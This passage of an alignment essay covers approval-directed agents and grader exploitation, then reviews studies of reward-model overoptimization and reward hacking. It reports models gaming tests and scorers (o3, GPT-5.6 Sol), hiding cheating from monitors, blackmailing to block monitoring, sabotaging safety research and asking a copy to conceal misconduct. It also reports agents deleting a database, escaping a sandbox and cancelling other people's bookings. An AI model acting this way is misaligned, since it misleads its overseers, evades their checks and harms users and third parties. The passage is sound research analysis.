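Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks approval-directed agents have much the same flaw as Yudkowsky's maximizers. The problem should be minor when the agent has only a few possible actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that fool whoever approves them.

His main example is a mother whose son is neglecting school. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or she can make him care about working hard. In the first case the son, "evaluation-child", has a reason to look for flaws in her judgment. Perhaps she overrates any plan that involves the attractive gym teacher. In the second case the son, "value-child", notices that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in maths, so he brings up the homework and walks away. He may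 compare a few plans first, but only to find one that gets the work done.

An AI design with one part that proposes plans and another that grades them resembles evaluation-child. It works only if the grader is right about the best-rated plan the first part can imagine. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. (A grader that gives full marks to one exact plan and zero to all others would be secure, but its designers would learn nothing from the search.)

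Turner describes values as influences on decisions that past rewards have built up. On this account, a liking for sweets consists of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet when hungry. A person who loses one of these habits still likes sweets. But if a system maximizes an objective over every possible plan, a single overrated plan is enough to make the objective fail. Turner writes that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". He adds that someone who slightly prefers pink diamonds and someone who slightly prefers white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an AI that wanted high diamond ratings would not.

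Turner tested the usual argument, that any imperfection in an agent's values leads to disaster under strong optimization, on his own presumably imperfect care for his brother. If the argument is right, a superintelligent Turner would give his brother a terrible future, but on introspection he believes he wouldn't. So either ordinary people care about one another perfectly, or he is mistaken about himself, or the argument is wrong. He later called his presentation somewhat confused but still thought the main point should stand.

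Critics doubted Turner's introspection. He trusts himself to notice if he starts to harm his brother, but his ability to notice is also imperfect. One critic argued that a medieval person with godlike power might sincerely impose a ruinous idea of goodness on everyone they loved. People have learned to care for others better partly because those others could object and resist.

Another critic suggested that caring about what a brother wants may be perfect in the sense that matters, because someone who cares like this corrects their mistakes as they learn. On that reading, Turner's concern for his brother is a pointer to his brother's values. The example then supports the view that a good pointer can replace a complete list of values, but it gives no reason to expect a good future from an agent that lacks concern for something the brother needs.

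### When the agent considers more plans

Turner's agent, value-child, can still fool himself. A correspondent imagined value-child reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake, but claimed that he isn't looking for such mistakes and, if he understands his own thinking, will try to avoid them.

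How much that helps depends on how many plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in a million looks wonderful to the agent but is a disaster by its own values, and the agent carries out any such plan it examines. Suppose also that an agent that reflects on its thinking avoids examining 99.9% of these plans.

| Plans considered | Chance of disaster without reflection | Chance with reflection |
|---|---|---|
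| 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

In this example, reflection lets the agent search a thousand times as many plans at the same risk, but it doesn't make an unlimited search safe. Turner's distinction still holds in one respect when the search is stronger. The agent has a reason to stop searching before the risk gets too high, or to improve its judgment first, whereas evaluation-child would regard the disastrous plan as a success.

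Some readers wondered whether this distinction is real. In Turner's sketch of a diamond-making agent, the program proposes five changes to its current plan, estimates how many diamonds each would lead to, and accepts the first improvement. This looks a lot like a planner with a grader, but Turner answers that nothing in the agent has learned to attack the estimate. Another critic pointed out that choosing among two or three plans is not safe in itself, since a strong selection process may have already picked those plans. Yudkowsky's warning that one strong stage of planning is enough to bring back an extreme plan applies here too.

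The same critic thought that Turner had replaced the risk of an agent tricking its evaluator with the risk of an agent acquiring slightly wrong values. If value-child cares only about hours at his desk, he will give up sleep and friends without fooling himself. Turner accepts the extreme case, writing that a superintelligent agent that values paperclips, doesn't care about people and optimizes the whole future would kill everyone. His argument weakens the claim that values must be exact, but it doesn't show that they can omit something important.

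An agent that reflects on its values could also gradually lose them. Turner expects his agent to judge any proposed change to its values by the values it already has, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This protects the agent against changes whose effects it can foresee. But if each revision weakened its concern for people by 0.1%, too little for it to notice, only about 37% of that concern would remain after 1,000 revisions.

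### An employee who checks first

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd proposes that the first AGIs should want only to follow their users' instructions, an aim he describes as "do what I mean and check". For example, a good employee who has to raise sales of one product won't do it by taking customers from another, because the boss might not want that. Even if the employee is certain that the boss longs for a holiday, they won't clear the boss's calendar for a month without asking.

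Such a system needs to know what people usually mean by what they say, not what they want in any deep sense, so nobody would have to solve ethics before switching it on. Herd estimates that language models already interpret what people mean correctly more than 90% of the time. Having the system describe its plan before acting can expose some of the remaining errors. If it misunderstands one instruction in ten, and this check exposes nine out of ten misunderstandings, one instruction in 100 still goes wrong. That error rate is acceptable for sales reports but not for anything irreversible. Users could also order the system to tell the truth about its motives and to stop on command.

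Herd proposes giving a system the goal of following people's instructions, which is narrower than the goal of pursuing their values. He says that a system that took this goal to an extreme could be as dangerous as any other maximizer. It might kill its user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt the work, or seize power to carry out every possible future command. Wanting to obey future commands also conflicts with shutting down when told to. Herd expects people to find and fix these problems by questioning the system while it is still weak, which requires its abilities to grow over months or years. He concedes that if its abilities grew very fast, the risks might rule the scheme out.

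He also expects instruction-following to worsen one danger, because obedient AGIs would leave power with whoever gives the orders. He thinks the most likely outcome is that engineers succeed but society fails, and that pausing AGI development would probably be wiser. He claims only that instruction-following is a better target than human values and that developers are more likely to choose it.

### Whether such an agent would become a maximizer

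An agent that does not explicitly maximize at first might start to later. It could modify itself, much as a satisficer may build a maximizer, or training could change it.

Turner thinks an agent that cares about diamonds would refuse to become a maximizer. One of his readers suggested asking such an agent to rate the plan "search everything and do whatever I score highest". If the agent knows that its scores are sometimes badly wrong, it will rate this plan poorly. But suppose it values diamonds in proportion to their number. Ordinary planning would yield 100, while an unrestricted search would yield either a million or, if the winning plan only looks good, none. The agent should refuse the search only if the chance of getting the million is below 1 in 10,000. It could also improve its judgment first and widen the search later, when its flaws give it less reason to hold back. As it does so,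 its treatment of people will depend more and more on how much of what they care about it also values.

The agent has less control over its training. Turner argues that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it without necessarily making the agent want rewards. If developers reward an agent for earning money, looking for flaws in its own evaluations brings no reward, so training gradually discourages the habit. A critic answered that this describes a dumb agent, because smart ones compare many plans instead of acting on the first. Another argued that some tasks can't be learned by copying people or by extensive practice, and that an agent can do them only by planning with a learned estimate of success. Developers who reward results will tend to favour whatever planning gets the best results, and for a while that may mean more search.

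Training on approval has a similar weakness. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that can alter the feedback the agent receives for them. One remedy is to have the supervisor judge an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. Tampering may still corrupt the feedback, but it no longer gives the tampering action a special advantage.

On the other side, one defender of approval-directed agents argued that pursuing power takes a very particular kind of behaviour, which maximization reliably produces but random errors in a predictor almost never would. Another writer pointed out that chess and Go programs have become superhuman without shutting down other programs to get more computing power. This is weak evidence about more general systems, since a chess program chooses only among legal moves. A correspondent of the same writer had wondered whether anyone could prove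 how little goal-directed behaviour is enough to make an agent completely goal-directed. These debates produced no such proof, so Yudkowsky's conjecture that approval agents will end up maximizing something remains unproven.

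## What trained AI systems show

Nobody has built a world-optimizer, so the evidence comes from language models with much smaller jobs, such as answering questions or writing code. When one of these models does something its makers didn't want, a strong search may have reached an extreme option. But the measure may also have been wrong about ordinary options, or the model may be applying a habit it learned in training, without searching at all. Only the first explanation directly supports the argument about world-optimizers.

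### Optimizing a reward model too hard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system optimizes a learned score harder. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they treated the ratings of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score. They used this model to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models, most of them far smaller, on those comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers for the score from one of these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

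With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The true score then closely follows

*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where *α* reflects the early gains and *β* the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. The table uses *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, which are only for illustration.

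| Answers generated | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 0 |

The decline is slow because each extra nat of divergence takes nearly three times as many answers. The last two rows go far beyond what Gao and colleagues tested.

If the proxy had differed from the true score only by well-behaved random noise, the true score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers in the training data may be better, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the optimizer keeps adding words after they stop helping. This is a mild form of edge instantiation, since the extreme option is only a rambling answer.

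Larger reward models and more training data gave better results and a gentler decline. A larger language model did not over-optimize more, though the researchers compared only two sizes. A penalty for departing from the original behaviour worked no better than stopping early, but they thought this might depend on their settings. Their models could not deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

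### Scores that fall, level off or never rise

The pattern can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score.

Checklists of criteria have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical checklists and tested on a different set of medical questions. Its true score rose to 31.2% over about 240 steps. By step 600, the proxy score had risen to 72%, but the true score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

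*Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, found no early improvement in accuracy at the checkpoints it measured. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while correct answers on 84 test questions fell from 42 to 28. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged divergence from the original model was below 0.01 at step 45, so a limit on divergence would have had to be extremely tight to prevent the early losses.

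Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models from three families and found that the true score levelled off instead of collapsing. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score came without any improvement in quality. Neither of their two kinds of proxy checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of tests the models trained on it made up details about things that don't exist. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its models dodged 67% to 98% of factual questions. So the attribute that the proxies omitted fell close to its minimum, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict, even though overall quality held up.

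Optimizing a flawed proxy can also steadily improve the true score, or lower it and then raise it again, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that results depend on how accurate the proxy is among the best responses, not on its average error. This agrees with the earlier results on tails.

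Developers can retrain the proxy while the model trains. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this in *k* equal stages should add *βd* log *k* to the true score, if *α* and *β* stay the same. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tried such updates with a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but over-optimization returned within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust. The repeated return of over-optimization resembles the cycle of patches in the happiness story, although each update corrected the whole score instead of forbidding one kind of answer.

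The harm from a poor objective also depends on which options the search can reach. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models design programs for solving logic puzzles and selected among the designs by score. The first program could usually solve puzzles with 453 variables. When the score was the share of 320-variable puzzles solved, 62 new designs brought no progress, presumably because there was little left to gain. When an expert's formula set the score instead, the search led to a program that could handle 2,560 variables in one run but only 640 in another. The poor objective only wasted computing time, because every option was a puzzle-solving program.

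These experiments show that optimizing a flawed measure can sacrifice what people wanted, and that stronger optimization often makes the loss worse. They are weaker evidence about how bad the loss would be with a world-optimizer, because the worst these systems could do was give a bad answer or write a useless program.

### Models told not to cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its makers did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports many cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. When asked to write a fast program, o3 returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed and disabled part of the timing. It hacked in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole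 scoring function in the research tasks.

On one research task, o3 hacked in all 21 runs. METR then added various instructions to that task and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack.

| Added instruction | Plans to hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 14 |

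With only 20 runs for each instruction, differences this small could easily be due to chance. At least in some cases, the model could identify that its plan went against what the user wanted. When it was asked ten times whether its plan to copy the computed answer followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that had learned to exploit its grader during reinforcement learning. The model exploited the grader 49.8% of the time with its training prompt and 53.6% of the time with a prompt that explicitly forbade doing so.

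Neither result is an example of a nearest unblocked strategy, because the models kept using the forbidden method. An instruction in a prompt does not change the objective that shaped a model in training. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so the hacking was probably a habit from training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found substantially more hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

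The o3 results are a real example of a system knowing what people want but not acting on it, and a world-optimizer could do the same. The results do not show that o3 was searching for the highest possible score. Its behavior may have been a habit, which might disappear in situations unlike those that produced it.

### When each loophole gets a patch

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of nearest unblocked strategy. The researchers built 72 simulated settings with rules to follow and outcomes to score, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A language model wrote plans, and a second model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the experimenters' system added a new rule against it to the prompt. Any later plan that broke one of these rules earned nothing.

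In the settings based on real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. In the drug patent setting, the first patch limited repeated 30-month delays to generic competitors, as a US law did in 2003. The next patches dealt with payments to delay generic drugs, which the US Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches covered practices that Congress has so far only considered restricting.

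Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds in five settings. The model reached its highest scores mostly early on, but it kept finding new loopholes. Many patches had targeted the visible form of a trick, and later plans often used the same trick in language that fitted the patches. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. This matches the heroin example, where a larger penalty had no effect on plans it didn't cover.

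Training was not responsible for most of the discoveries. The untrained model found 54% of the historical loopholes when it generated the same number of plans without any patches. It may have read about many of them, since they are public record. In settings with invented loopholes, training did no better than the best other method.

The training also directly rewarded the behavior the theory predicts, because a plan earned an extra half point if it obeyed every patch and beat the best score so far. Liu and colleagues show that a search rewarded for high scores can keep finding gaps in a growing list of rules, but not that a model would do this if its training had rewarded fulfilling the purpose of the rules. They describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world damage.

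According to METR, OpenAI found that training a model not to exploit a task sometimes led it to cheat in ways that were harder for a monitor to catch. METR recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring software and fixing them, instead of penalizing the model for the hacks the monitor detects. This is still patching, but once a flaw is fixed, exploiting it earns no reward even if the monitor would miss the attempt.

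### When a correction carries over

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test for it in another. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that any answer passed. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Some of the others also learned to cheat if they first trained on worked examples from a stronger model, even though only 1.2% of those examples involved cheating. One of them ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.

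After this training, the model also cheated more often on other programming problems, but in a different way. Instead of disabling the test, as it had learned to do, it wrote programs that recognized the visible test cases and returned the expected answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards.

Khalifa and colleagues next reduced the reward for cheating during training. An honest solution scored 1 point, a failure scored 0, and a cheat scored 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.75, an honest attempt has a higher average reward than cheating if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The penalties brought cheating on the puzzles below 20% and let honest performance recover. They also reduced cheating on the programming problems from 38% to 15%, and on a harder set from 14% to 3%, although training had never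 penalized the trick the model used there.

This result counts against the idea that forbidding one exploit always leads a model to another. Training weakened something the two exploits had in common, without the model having to infer a general rule against cheating. That fits Turner's view of values as habits strengthened by past rewards.

The difference from Liu and colleagues' experiment probably comes from how complete the prohibition was. In the puzzle files, every way of cheating involved an improper edit that a simple file comparison could catch. The penalty covered all such edits, so training had no unblocked variant left to reward. In the simulated regulations, each patch closed one loophole and left others that still earned reward.

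*The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports another encouraging result, from adding a term to the training objective that did not depend on detecting particular exploits. Hacking fell to almost zero under all four prompts tested, including the one used in training, while the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Designers may be able to discourage a whole family of exploits without listing them, at least in small models with simple tasks.

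How a model interprets its training can matter as much as what the training rewards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a language model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could generally pass only by cheating. The model learned to cheat almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as blackmailing someone to block a new monitoring system or framing a colleague. The result independently replicated a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that had learned to hack programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

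The model still cheated when its training prompt stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. But it scored about the same on other misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the remedy may not work for every model.

They then tried to teach the same lesson in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model began to speak well of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinion of a rule can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from the rule. This is a problem for Armstrong's proposal to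 treat patches as information about what people want.

The training did not reward blackmail, which is not a close variant of passing a faulty test. Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies would not have predicted this behaviour, because nothing in the experiment searched for the option most similar to a forbidden one. The result is better evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, for better or worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a habit will stay within the task that produced it, even if the system never becomes a maximizer.

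### Unwanted routes to ordinary tasks

By 2026, models cheated often enough to make some measurements of their ability nearly meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one software task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

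| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and says the wording of prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

The tests were flawed because a program could pass them without doing the work, and the model was probably also applying a habit from training. These routes are unintended, but most are not extreme. Copying a hidden answer may be easier than working it out. Still, as with the broomstick's threshold, giving the model a task with a clear endpoint did not make it use acceptable means.

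METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, because training might only have taught that model to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, according to incidents that OpenAI shared with METR. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

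*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes cases outside ordinary programming tests. In April, an agent doing a routine job at a company deleted the company's database and all its backups while trying to solve a problem. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing left its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. In a case reported in August, a user wanted a place in a full gym class, and the agent got one by cancelling other people's reservations.

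The gym case fits the 100-unit example well. The class had a fixed number of places, so the agent could get its user a place only by taking someone else's, and the request did not mention other people. But the agent did not need a powerful search to find that option. The database case looks more like a blunder, since nothing in the account suggests that losing the backups helped the agent with its job. Restricting the agent's access would have prevented the loss, but a less ambitious search might not have.

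Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. Their article describes cases but gives no rates, so it does not show how often such departures happen. They argue that AI does not yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. METR's tests of o3 suggest another explanation for some failures, because o3 could identify its plan as contrary to the user's intention but had still produced it.

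All these agents had limited tasks, which counts against a strong version of the irrelevance claim. Even an agent that books gym classes must give some weight to other people's bookings. Nothing suggests that any of these agents had a limit like a quantilizer's, so the cases don't test limited optimization. They don't test a world-optimizer either, since the gym agent had nothing more to gain once its user had a place in the class.
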